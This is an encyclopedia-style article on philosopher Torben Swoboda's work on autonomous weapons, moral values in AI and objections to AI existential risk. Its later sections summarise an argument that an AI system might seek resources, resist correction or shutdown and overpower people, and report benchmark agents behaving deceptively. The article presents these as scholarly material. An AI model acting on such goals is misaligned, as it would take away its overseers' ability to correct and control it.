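# Torben Swoboda: career and work on AI ethics and existential risk

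## Career, research topics and collaborators

Torben Swoboda is a philosopher who writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Swoboda's recent papers list affiliations with the Institute of Philosophy at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and Vlerick Business School in Brussels. Swoboda is probably best known for contributing to the debate over whether AI could end humanity. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out three objections that critics of this worry often raise in the press, each as premises and a conclusion, and judged that none gives a compelling reason to dismiss the worry. Swoboda has also written on responsibility for autonomous weapons and on moral values in machines.

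Swoboda and six co-authors use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly, to also cover a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which humanity could never recover. Swoboda and colleagues chose the narrower sense because the debate over AI is mostly about extinction. Their definition therefore excludes a permanent tyranny entrenched by AI if it does not kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with numerical rewards, so that it learns which actions lead to high reward.

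### The record in order of date

The earliest documented step in Swoboda's career is the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which Springer published in 2017 in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, edited by the philosopher Vincent C. Müller. Swoboda, the sole author, rejected the view that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the wrongs such weapons cause. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists one later work that cites the chapter, a 2021 article by Nicholas Smith and Darby Vickers in *Ethics and Information Technology*. The archive's entry gives no affiliation for Swoboda, so it does not show whether Swoboda was already at Leuven.

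The next paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024), came seven years later and argued that a decision-making machine can carry moral values in its design. Swoboda was the corresponding author, with a KU Leuven email address. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the paper in August 2025, according to the computer-science bibliography page *Torben Swoboda*.

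By then the paper on existential risk was already available as a preprint, dated January 2025. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, the peer-reviewed version by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026 (volume 28, issue 1, article 7). Swoboda and Lauwaert are the corresponding authors. These papers and bibliographic entries do not list Swoboda's degrees, thesis, supervisor or current post.

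The titles of Swoboda's publications move over time from weapons to machine ethics to extinction. Swoboda gives no reason for the change, but the subjects overlap more than the titles suggest. The 2024 paper uses autonomous weapons as an example of machines that must tell legitimate targets from civilians, and it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the idea of building moral values into AI to protect against harm.

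Each of Swoboda's co-written papers gives its own reason for the inquiry. In 2024, Swoboda and Lauwaert asked whether technology is necessarily value-free. They reasoned that if it is, research on aligning AI with human values is attempting something conceptually impossible. The 2025 paper began from an imbalance in the literature. Academics had developed the case for existential risk at length, but its critics had mostly replied in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, where they did not have to lay out their premises.

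### A doctoral project on reinforcement learning

Between the first and second papers, on 19 November 2021, a doctoral project called *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical AI* began, according to its entry on researchportal.be. The same register's profile of Swoboda's co-author, *Lode Lauwaert*, lists the project among Lauwaert's, with private funding from within Belgium. Neither entry names the doctoral researcher. The topic and the link to Lauwaert would both fit Swoboda, who later wrote with Lauwaert that reinforcement learning is one of the two popular ways to build artificial agents (AI systems that pursue goals by acting in an environment with some autonomy). But Lauwaert's list includes several AI projects, and a shared topic does not establish that this one was Swoboda's.

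The project starts from the record of reinforcement learning in robotics, self-driving cars and the board game Go, and examines whether it also suits ethical decisions. In the standard formulation, an agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Anything meant to influence the agent's choices has to be reflected in those rewards.

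This makes duty-based, or deontological, ethics a hard case, and the project singles it out. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce the better result. Suppose a designer wants an agent that never lies and attaches a penalty of 100 to every lie. An agent that maximises reward will still lie whenever it expects the lie to earn more than 100, and a bigger penalty only raises that threshold. An infinite penalty removes the threshold, but almost every course of action carries some slight chance of ending in a lie. All of those courses then have an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent cannot rank them. A penalty also fails to capture the way a duty binds. An agent that minimises its own lies over time will tell one today to avoid telling several tomorrow, which a strict duty of honesty forbids.

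The designer might instead remove lying from the available actions and let the rewards rank the rest. That could work if somebody can specify what counts as a lie. The duty would then be a constraint outside the reward function, set by someone else. Whether reinforcement learning had accommodated duty-based ethics, or had only operated within that constraint, would depend on whether one counts the constraint as part of the method.

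Another part of the project concerns the objective function, the rule that fixes what the agent is to maximise. Because such rules are hard to write by hand, researchers often have a system infer them from people's choices or from their ratings of its behaviour. One question in the project is whether these approaches are methodologically flawed. For example, someone who keeps buying cigarettes may value smoking above health, or may value health but lack the willpower to stop. The purchases are consistent with both accounts, however many the system observes. To decide between them, the system needs an assumption about how closely people's choices follow their values, which it cannot get from the choices alone. The project's keywords include rational choice theory, which models people as choosing consistently in line with their preferences, and its listed disciplines include economic methodology.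 Economists have long disputed the same inference from choices to preferences.

Even a perfect method of learning one person's values would leave the project's remaining question, which is how (if at all) an agent can be aligned with the values of several people. An old puzzle about voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, shows one difficulty. Imagine a household robot with time for a single chore and three residents to please:

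- Anna prefers cleaning to cooking, and cooking to gardening.
- Ben prefers cooking to gardening, and gardening to cleaning.
- Chris prefers gardening to cleaning, and cleaning to cooking.

Two of the three residents prefer cleaning to cooking, two prefer cooking to gardening, and two prefer gardening to cleaning. No assignment of reward numbers to the chores can reproduce these majorities, because cleaning would need a higher number than cooking, cooking a higher number than gardening, and gardening a higher number than cleaning. Adding up how strongly each resident feels, instead of counting votes, would require someone to decide how Anna's strength of feeling compares with Ben's. The register's outline of the project contains only the three questions, without worked cases or results.

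### The co-authors

Lode Lauwaert is the only co-author shared by Swoboda's two co-written papers. CECIIS's *Ethics of risk in the context of AI*, a notice for a 2023 conference talk, describes Lauwaert as a professor at KU Leuven who holds the university's Chair Ethics and AI. Lauwaert's earliest project on the research register, from 2008 to 2013, was about French philosophers' readings of the Marquis de Sade, and a shorter one on the philosophy of psychopathology followed. By 2021 Lauwaert was publishing on AI and moral responsibility and had written *Wij, robots*, a book in Dutch on technology and AI.

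The 2023 talk touched on the first and last topics on Swoboda's list. Some philosophers hold that people cannot be responsible for what an AI system does unless they control it directly. Critics answer that people can be responsible if they know, or should know, the risk they take in using it. Lauwaert objected that this answer relies on a notion of risk that nobody has properly developed for AI.

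Ann-Katrien Oimann and Andrew P. Rebera both work in the Department of Behavioural Sciences at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and are affiliated with Leuven's Institute of Philosophy. Oimann trained in philosophy and law. According to *Ann-Katrien Oimann*, a profile by the university network Europaeum, Oimann's doctoral research concerned the morality of lethal autonomous weapons and the problem of attributing responsibility for what they do. A project described in nearly the same words has been on Lauwaert's list since February 2021. Swoboda's first paper was therefore on a subject of active interest to these colleagues, though the paper Swoboda and Oimann wrote together is on a different one.

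Risto Uuk is affiliated with KU Leuven's sociology department and the Brussels office of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and the seven authors discuss the letter in their paper. Uuk therefore helped assess objections to existential risk while affiliated with an organisation that has a public position on it. The affiliation appears on the paper's first page, and readers can test each premise regardless of who wrote it, but the affiliation is relevant to judging how the authors selected their evidence.

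The other two authors are Bartlomiej Chomanski, in the philosophy department of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland, and Carina Prunkl, in the Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. The paper does not specify who contributed what, so its views belong to all seven jointly.

### The Leuven conferences

Lauwaert's chair and the Ramsey Lab organised a conference on the paper's subject at the Institute of Philosophy in Leuven from 26 to 28 May 2025, after the preprint had appeared but before journal publication. The call for papers appeared in PhilEvents' *Large-Scale Risks of AI*. The keynote speakers were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song and the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. The organisers named three dangers: loss of control over AI systems, malicious use by terrorists, and careless development under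 competitive pressure.

Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025), who took part in the conference, described in *RAI at KU Leuven* an audience of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and policy makers, and talks on topics ranging from the moral status of AI to its economic effects. They contributed a framework for judging methods that explain an AI system's behaviour. Its criteria included how faithfully a method represents the system and whether it still works on the largest systems. Another participant, Manon Kempermann, wrote in *Thoughts from the International Conference on Large Scale AI Risk in Leuven* that most presenters had some background in philosophy. Kempermann valued the mixture of disciplines, and observed that technical arguments about safety often leave out society, while some philosophical solutions are proposed without regard to what engineers can build.

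Rebera circulated the call for a second conference, planned for 23 and 24 June 2026. This time the chair's partner was the Future of Life Institute, and the announced keynote speakers were Roman Yampolskiy and Werner Stengg. Neither the two calls nor the two participants' accounts mention Swoboda, so any part Swoboda played in the conferences is undocumented. Their subjects still clearly overlap with Swoboda's work. Rebera (2025), in *The Large-Scale Risks of AI*, invited papers on whether developers could write human morality explicitly into language models, and on what "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" precisely mean. Swoboda and colleagues had found confusion about the meaning of these terms on both sides of the debate.

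## Responsibility for autonomous weapons and moral values in machines

Swoboda's 2017 paper replies to an argument against letting machines choose whom to kill. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the wrongs of a truly autonomous weapon, and that sending one into battle is therefore unethical. Philosophers call this alleged lack of responsibility a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview that lists Swoboda's paper among the work on automated warfare, includes Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which says that a gap exists when a minimal agent does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would be. A landslide leaves no gap because it is not an agent.

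### Sparrow's argument and Swoboda's reply

Sparrow started from the just war rule that somebody must be answerable for the people killed in war, above all for civilians. He argued that an army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies "like vermin", leaves their relatives without an explanation, and makes war crimes impossible to prosecute. He accepted that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objected only to weapons that typically do so.

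In Sparrow's main example, an aircraft under the control of an AI system bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not mistaken them for fighters. It knows that they are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered three candidates for the dock:

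- **The programmers** are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander** who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target. A shell does not choose its target, however, and the more a weapon really does choose, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.
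- **The machine** could bear responsibility only if punishment could make it suffer. A machine that suffered as people do would be a moral person, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nothing, morally speaking.

Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are capable enough to act on their own but not mature enough to answer for what they do. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But Sparrow expected armies to abandon the requirement, because combat is getting too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link to the operator.

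In the abstract of *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Swoboda replies that the programmer controls when and how the weapon learns and can predict its "non-local behaviour", and that this is enough for the programmer to bear responsibility.

Swoboda's point about control over learning directly answers the comparison with parents. A manufacturer can train a weapon, test it and switch off further learning before delivery, so that the weapon in the field is the one that passed the tests. It may still behave badly in a place unlike the test range, so Swoboda also needs the claim about prediction. The abstract does not define "non-local", but a chess program illustrates one plausible reading. The programmers of a strong chess program cannot predict its next move, but they can confidently predict that it will usually win. Likewise, a weapon's programmer might be unable to predict whether it will fire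 at a particular person, but know from testing how often it mistakes civilians for fighters.

Sparrow had already conceded that if a weapon's autonomy only makes it hard to predict, using it resembles using artillery, and the commander is responsible for the results. Sparrow and Swoboda disagree about whether autonomy involves more than unpredictability. Sparrow thought it does, because an autonomous machine could choose differently, but admitted that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". Swoboda can assign responsibility for weapons that engineers can actually build without having to explain such a power.

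The example of the surrendering soldiers is harder for Swoboda because the machine classifies its victims correctly and kills them anyway. A low rate of mistaken identity would not protect them. The programmer would also have to predict what the weapon will do when it has identified people correctly. Others doubt that programmers can predict even the ordinary cases. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus finds some of the standard objections to autonomous weapons unconvincing, but concludes that the weapons are problematic at present because they are unpredictable.

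### Whether fewer mistakes would justify the weapons

Swoboda also gave a consequentialist argument for autonomous weapons, which judges them by their results. If a weapon mistakes illegitimate targets for legitimate ones less often than human soldiers do, using it can be expected to save lives. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose soldiers encounter 1,000 civilians, misclassify 5% of them and attack those 50. If machines in the same situations misclassify 2% and attack 20, replacing the soldiers spares 30 people.

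That result assumes the number of encounters stays the same. But a government that no longer risks its own troops may go to war more readily. If the machines encounter 3,000 civilians instead of 1,000, they attack 60, more than the soldiers would have attacked.

Swoboda advised caution about introducing the weapons for several reasons. The abstract names one, the risk of hacking. In the same invented example, a 5% chance over the 1,000 encounters that an enemy would seize control of the machines and use them to kill 600 civilians would cancel the expected saving of 30 lives. Soldiers can also turn on civilians, but a single software flaw could let an enemy take over a whole army of machines.

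Some civilians can also face a higher risk even when fewer die in total. If 50 of the 1,000 civilians are farmers carrying tools that look like rifles, and 10 of the machines' 20 mistakes are among them, each farmer's risk is one in five. With soldiers who made mistakes at the same rate for everyone, it would have been one in twenty. By Swoboda's argument, this is still an improvement because 30 fewer people die. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defended the use of some killer robots, but held that the crucial question is whether the robots redistribute risk fairly.

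### Blame for a single killing

A person can know that a weapon will wrongly attack about 20 civilians in every 1,000 without knowing which 20. Swoboda's reply to Sparrow depends on whether this general knowledge is enough to make someone responsible for a particular death.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that draws partly on Lauwaert's earlier work, argues that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control when it happened. It gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver is still responsible because they knew the risk and decided to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot foresee when or where it will go wrong, but can foresee that it may kill civilians or destroy their homes. Not knowing this would be no excuse, because a commander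 has a duty to find out. The chapter therefore treats the user as the most obvious culprit, whereas for Swoboda it was the programmer. The argument still allows for a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The driver's case is persuasive partly because driving with a known risk of seizures sounds reckless. A driver who has had no seizures for ten years, takes the prescribed medicine and has a doctor's permission to drive still knows that a seizure is possible, but far fewer people would blame this driver for the same accident. Knowing about a risk seems to make someone blameworthy only if taking the risk was wrong.

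The two halves of Swoboda's paper are in tension. The consequentialist argument is that an autonomous weapon should be used because it would attack fewer civilians than soldiers would. If the argument succeeds, the people who build and deploy the weapon are taking a justified risk, and a stronger case for using it makes it harder to say what they did wrong when it kills a civilian.

Simpson and Müller try to solve this problem by separating responsibility from blame. Suppose regulators accept that an anti-malarial drug will make up to one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. A single patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets that standard, which depends on how many other patients have hallucinated. If the drug does meet it, the company is responsible for the harm because it knowingly sells a product that can cause it, but the company is not blameworthy. Similarly, a weapon's programmer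 might owe an explanation for a death without deserving punishment.

This would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who thought that relatives should learn who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. They would learn why somebody accepted a 2% error rate, but not why anybody chose to kill this person, because nobody did. Sparrow objected to anti-personnel mines for the same reason, even though a minelayer can also estimate casualties in advance. *Responsibility Gaps* points to a further difficulty, because it describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that people bear and the amount that seems warranted. If the bombing of surrendering soldiers seems to warrant holding someone responsible for a war crime, a programmer who made a reasonable decision about error rates does not bear that much responsibility.

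Simpson and Müller take up Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers but draw the opposite conclusion. They see no responsibility gap when children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, kill civilians, because its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped arm the children are responsible. In their view, anyone who gives a weapon to a child or machine not competent to use it is responsible for the result. This seems right for incompetent machines, but it leaves open who is to blame when a competent one makes a rare mistake.

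The 2025 chapter also includes the fallback position that a responsibility gap might not matter much. Engineers can repair the system so that the failure doesn't happen again, and a community can affirm the worth of the dead in other ways, such as at a funeral. But the victim's own side usually holds the funeral, while Sparrow's demand was addressed to the side that did the killing. An official apology or an inquiry would come closer to meeting that demand.

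### From ranking options to embodying a value

The 2017 paper is about who is responsible for a machine's choices. In their 2024 paper, Swoboda and Lauwaert turned to whether such a machine can have moral values built into it. They argued against the neutrality thesis, the claim that technology cannot itself carry values, which come only from how people use it. Research on biased algorithms had already suggested that AI systems can carry something undesirable, and Swoboda and Lauwaert asked whether these systems could also carry a moral value, such as honesty or fairness, in a desirable way.

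Swoboda and Lauwaert's main opponent was the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defended the value neutrality of technology in 2014. Pitt argued, among other things, that people can perceive only matter in an object, not values. Swoboda and Lauwaert replied that this takes the word "laden" too literally. In their view, calling a technology laden with a value means that its design gives good reason to expect results in line with that value.

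Pitt's other argument starts from the premise that a value is an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to bring it about. Critics of neutrality often cite the low bridges that the American planner Robert Moses supposedly used to keep Black people away, a story that some scholars dispute. Pitt argues that even if such a story were true, it would show only the planner's values, because a bridge does not decide anything.

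Swoboda and Lauwaert accepted most of this account and used it against Pitt. They argued that values determine how options are ranked. Suppose a customer in a bookshop finds a book too expensive and notices that the shopkeeper is busy and there are no cameras. Because she is honest, she ranks putting the book back above stealing it. Artificial agents also rank options and act on the ranking, so Pitt's reason for denying values to bridges does not apply to them. Pitt could answer that ranking is not the same as endorsing. A chess program ranks winning moves highest because its designers wanted it to, and on Pitt's view the preference might still belong to the designers.

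Swoboda and Lauwaert recognised that ranking alone would not show that an agent embodies a value. They used the philosopher James Moor's example of a cash machine, which reports balances truthfully but only follows instructions and has no representation of honesty. Moor calls it an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent contains a model of morality and applies it to its options. Swoboda and Lauwaert concluded that an agent embodies a value if such a model causes it to uphold the value reliably. They did not claim that the agent is conscious or has the full moral standing of a person.

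The cash machine is still a problem for their argument. Anyone who understands its design can expect it to report balances truthfully, so it meets their own test for being laden with a value. If that test is enough, ordinary technology is already a counterexample to the neutrality thesis, and the ability to make decisions is not essential. If a machine also needs an inner model of morality, good behaviour is not enough to show that it has a value, because a machine without such a model might behave equally well.

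Swoboda and Lauwaert left open whether a machine embodies a value only if its designers intended it to. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel thinks intention is required, while critics reply that a design can make a result likely whether or not anyone wanted it. Requiring intention would mean that a hiring program that rejects women by accident embodies no bias. In Swoboda and Lauwaert's own cases the designers do intend the value, which the two thought strengthened their argument. Intention also makes it easier to assign responsibility. An explicit ethical agent has goals of its own in some sense but cannot answer for them, which is roughly how Sparrow saw autonomous weapons. If people deliberately gave it those goals, they can be asked to answer for them.

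### An artificial conscience and an ethical prompt

The first of the two methods Swoboda and Lauwaert examined is an artificial conscience for a reinforcement-learning agent. Engineers train a language model on everyday situations that people labelled according to their moral intuitions. The model then gives each action open to the agent an immorality score, and a higher score lowers the reward the agent expects from it. In the bookshop, returning the book might score −1 and stealing it +2.

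Suppose the agent expects a reward of 5 for stealing the book and 3 for returning it. Subtracting the immorality scores, 2 for stealing and −1 for returning, gives 3 and 4, so the agent returns the book. If it expected a reward of 9 for stealing, the results would be 7 and 4, and it would steal the book. The conscience therefore has the same weakness as a fixed penalty for lying.

The second method, ethical prompting, is to write the values into a language model's instructions. The paper's example is an instruction to be kind, not to lie, steal or harm others, and not to be greedy or power-hungry.

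The evidence for both methods comes from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It has 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Pan and colleagues labelled the scenes and actions for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, manipulation and unfairness, and ran the agents through the games. Swoboda and Lauwaert interpreted the results and did no experiments of their own.

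| Comparison | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agent with a conscience, against the same agent without one | 10 categories | Deception, betrayal, trespassing |
| GPT-4 with an ethical prompt, against GPT-4 without one | 12 categories | Deception (marginally) |

GPT-4 behaved best of all when its instructions also told it not to care about collecting the games' achievements, some of which require bad behaviour, such as being very mean to a child. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggested that the conscience did badly on deception because its training data did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, and that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical choice. They could not check because they had no access to the data.

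These results are from 2023, and later models have long surpassed GPT-4. The results show that both methods changed how agents behaved, but not that the agents' decisions were "consistently aligned" with moral values, as the paper concludes, because an agent can do better than an amoral one and still often do wrong. Honesty is one of the paper's main examples of a value that AI can embody, yet deception is the one category in which both methods made agents behave worse. The evidence is better for avoiding harm, although the labels there are debatable too. In one scene, Swoboda and Lauwaert call it immoral to shoot a man who has just aimed a rifle at the player and promised to kill him, though many people would call it self-defence.

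A prompt also raises the question of whether the value is in the machine or only in the instruction. The same model may behave quite differently if an operator deletes the prompt or replaces it with an order to be ruthless, but this doesn't settle the question, because an engineer can also disconnect an artificial conscience. The more important difference is that the conscience gives the agent a model of morality it lacked, while the prompt relies on what the language model learned in training. An instruction not to steal, for example, works only if the language model can already recognise stealing. When a company sells the model and prompt together, the value seems to belong to the whole product. A single such product would refute the claim that technology is necessarily neutral.

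Newer research relevant to Moor's distinction has looked for values inside the models themselves. The experiments in *BACH-V* (2026) used probes, small programs that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes could tell values apart whether a model was reading about a value in the abstract, interpreting an event or making a decision. Suppressing the pattern for a value changed the model's decisions. This is better evidence of an explicit ethical agent than a game score, because it shows that the model uses an internal representation of the value. It does not show that the model endorses the value, since a skilled liar also needs a concept of honesty. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that language models have an intrinsic value system with a measurable structure, and that the values they express are not just an unpredictable side effect of prompting.

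Other recent results suggest that designers cannot easily instil one value at a time. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers used training and prompts to give models particular values. Whichever value they chose, the models then expressed more empathy and gave users more validation.

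## Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

In a 2024 paper, Swoboda and Lauwaert asked whether engineers can build good values into a machine. In January 2025, they and five colleagues released a paper about critics who think human extinction, the worst consequence of failing to do so, already gets too much attention. One of these critics, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, told *El País* in 2024 that focusing on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

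Swoboda and colleagues are partly right that scholars have seldom worked out such objections. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found few critics among them, and concluded that the critics seem to publish elsewhere. But the preprint somewhat understates the scholarly opposition. It cites the philosopher David Thorstad only for a blog post, although he had also published a journal article in 2024 against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. Grba (2025) has since argued in *Insidious Imaginaries* that the dominant ideas in existential risk studies support the aspirations of the technology industry.

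Swoboda and colleagues set out an objection as premises and a conclusion, then ask whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. They do not attribute a whole argument to any one critic, and they admit that they care more about the line of thought than about what each person meant. This lets them test reasoning scattered across interviews and opinion pieces, but a critic can always reply that they refuted a version of the argument that nobody holds.

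Swoboda and colleagues test objections and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Even if every objection in the paper fails, extinction from AI could still be very improbable. The version published in March 2026 has the same abstract as the preprint, so the aims and the choice of arguments did not change.

### Two routes to extinction

The paper describes two ways AI could cause human extinction. In the first, which does not require superintelligence, people bring it about by accident or by misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and others took an AI system designed to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known.

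In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival. The reasoning has five steps:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found he could not eat.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI system has reason to keep running, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goal, because these help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
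3. The system improves its own intelligence repeatedly until it is superintelligent.
4. People notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or switch it off, and it resists.
5. They fail, because it is much better than they are at planning and persuasion.

Thorstad (2026) disputes the second step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish the strong version needed to show that AI will disempower humanity. For example, money is useful for almost any goal, but it does not follow that almost anyone with a goal will try to take all the money in the world. Swoboda and colleagues outline the five steps but do not defend them in detail.

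The two routes matter for the charge of distraction because work on the first can apply to products already on sale, as when a company tests whether its chatbot helps people make a pathogen. The paper's narrow definition of existential risk also matters, because it separates extinction from harms such as disinformation. On Ord's broader definition, disinformation that permanently wrecked a society's ability to govern itself might be part of an existential catastrophe, and it would be harder to say that one problem distracts from the other.

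### The critics' case

Critics think companies benefit when politicians, journalists and researchers spend their limited time on the distant future. The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens the arguments for regulating the industry. It also argues that talk of doomsday allows a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate.

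According to Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru went further and called the existential threat a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. She also questioned the credibility of those who switch from praising AI to warning about it. In the blog post, Thorstad argued that companies use the subject to look concerned about safety while escaping pressure over the harm they already cause. Thorstad thought political leaders do something similar to draw attention away from their own failures.

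Supporting rules for machines that do not yet exist is a plausible strategy for a company. The company loses little by doing so, and if lawmakers spend a year on such rules, it looks responsible and its current products get less scrutiny.

If talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, the people harmed may have little say in the debate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning by Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The paper adds that mostly wealthy groups in the global North have these fears, while misinformation was already doing damage in Kenya before today's language models existed.

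### Testing the four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues reduce this argument to two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. Together, the premises imply that it does distract from those harms.

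For each effect, the authors ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Their answers are roughly these:

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly; many others take part | Probably not; they were already powerful | It could |
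| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence | Evidence suggests other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent evidence suggests otherwise | Evidence points the other way | In principle |

As written, the first premise is false if any of the four effects is missing, but a critic doesn't need all four. If corporate lobbying alone drew lawmakers away from present harms, the conclusion would be true even if investors and executives behaved as they would have anyway. Claiming only one effect would make the first premise easier to prove but the second harder, since that effect alone would have to cause the distraction. Swoboda and colleagues examine the effects one by one, so their reply doesn't depend on the wording. However, the four effects don't include an arms race, which *Nature* and Thorstad both worried about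 and which the paper mentions in its summary of their views.

The paper's reply is most convincing on investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, after the release of ChatGPT. That release could easily have caused both the spending and the alarm about existential risk. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems.

Swoboda and his co-authors point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society, not only executives, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. They add that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. That comparison also helps the critics, because it makes it seem odd that AI executives advertise the possibility of extinction. The critics explain this by arguing that a distant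 danger is easier to discuss than a present one.

The evidence on corporate framing is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini system "unacceptable" in 2024, and that Google took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to public embarrassment, but not which risks it raises when it lobbies. They also cite a complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, and infer that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of all harms. But a company could silence its staff about its own products and still talk publicly about the distant future.

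They also argue that the strategy would be risky for companies, because frightened voters and politicians might demand regulation now. That is a good reason to doubt that companies would all adopt it deliberately. The argument is a weaker reply to Thorstad, whose complaint could be true of companies that simply find the subject convenient.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, in practice as well as in principle. For example, someone worried about present harms might want to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider this ineffective. The argument's conclusion does not specify an amount, so even a little distraction is enough to make it true. Swoboda and colleagues dispute that the distraction is large, relying on a 2023 blog post in which Erich Grunewald found that search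 interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on present harms were still receiving funds. That is some evidence against a collapse of interest, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition.

The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain emphasised existential risk. The authors consider this normal for an international meeting on global problems, and observe that climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat loss. But governments also hold separate summits on biodiversity, so the comparison would be more reassuring if present harms from AI had a forum of similar standing.

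### The political examples since 2024

The preprint's main evidence about legislators comes from California and the White House. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. That month he also vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that might be just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues took this as a sign that politicians were dealing with present problems and scrutinising proposals about future ones.

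A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, so the 2024 veto is no longer good evidence that politicians avoid such laws. SB 53 does not show that politicians neglect present harms either, since about two weeks later Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 53 also places duties on companies now, whereas the proposals Swoboda and colleagues saw as a possible distraction would regulate companies only once AI reached certain capabilities.

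The other example was President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the month in which the preprint appeared, so it is no longer an example of current American policy on present harms. The revocation is poor evidence for the Distraction Argument, though, because it removed protections against existential risk as well as present harms: the order had also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump's replacement order aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In this case, economic and national competition seems more likely than fear of extinction to displace work on present harms.

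### Experiments with headlines

The political examples can show that a government worked on both kinds of risk, but not what it would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Experiments can make that comparison, at least for public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

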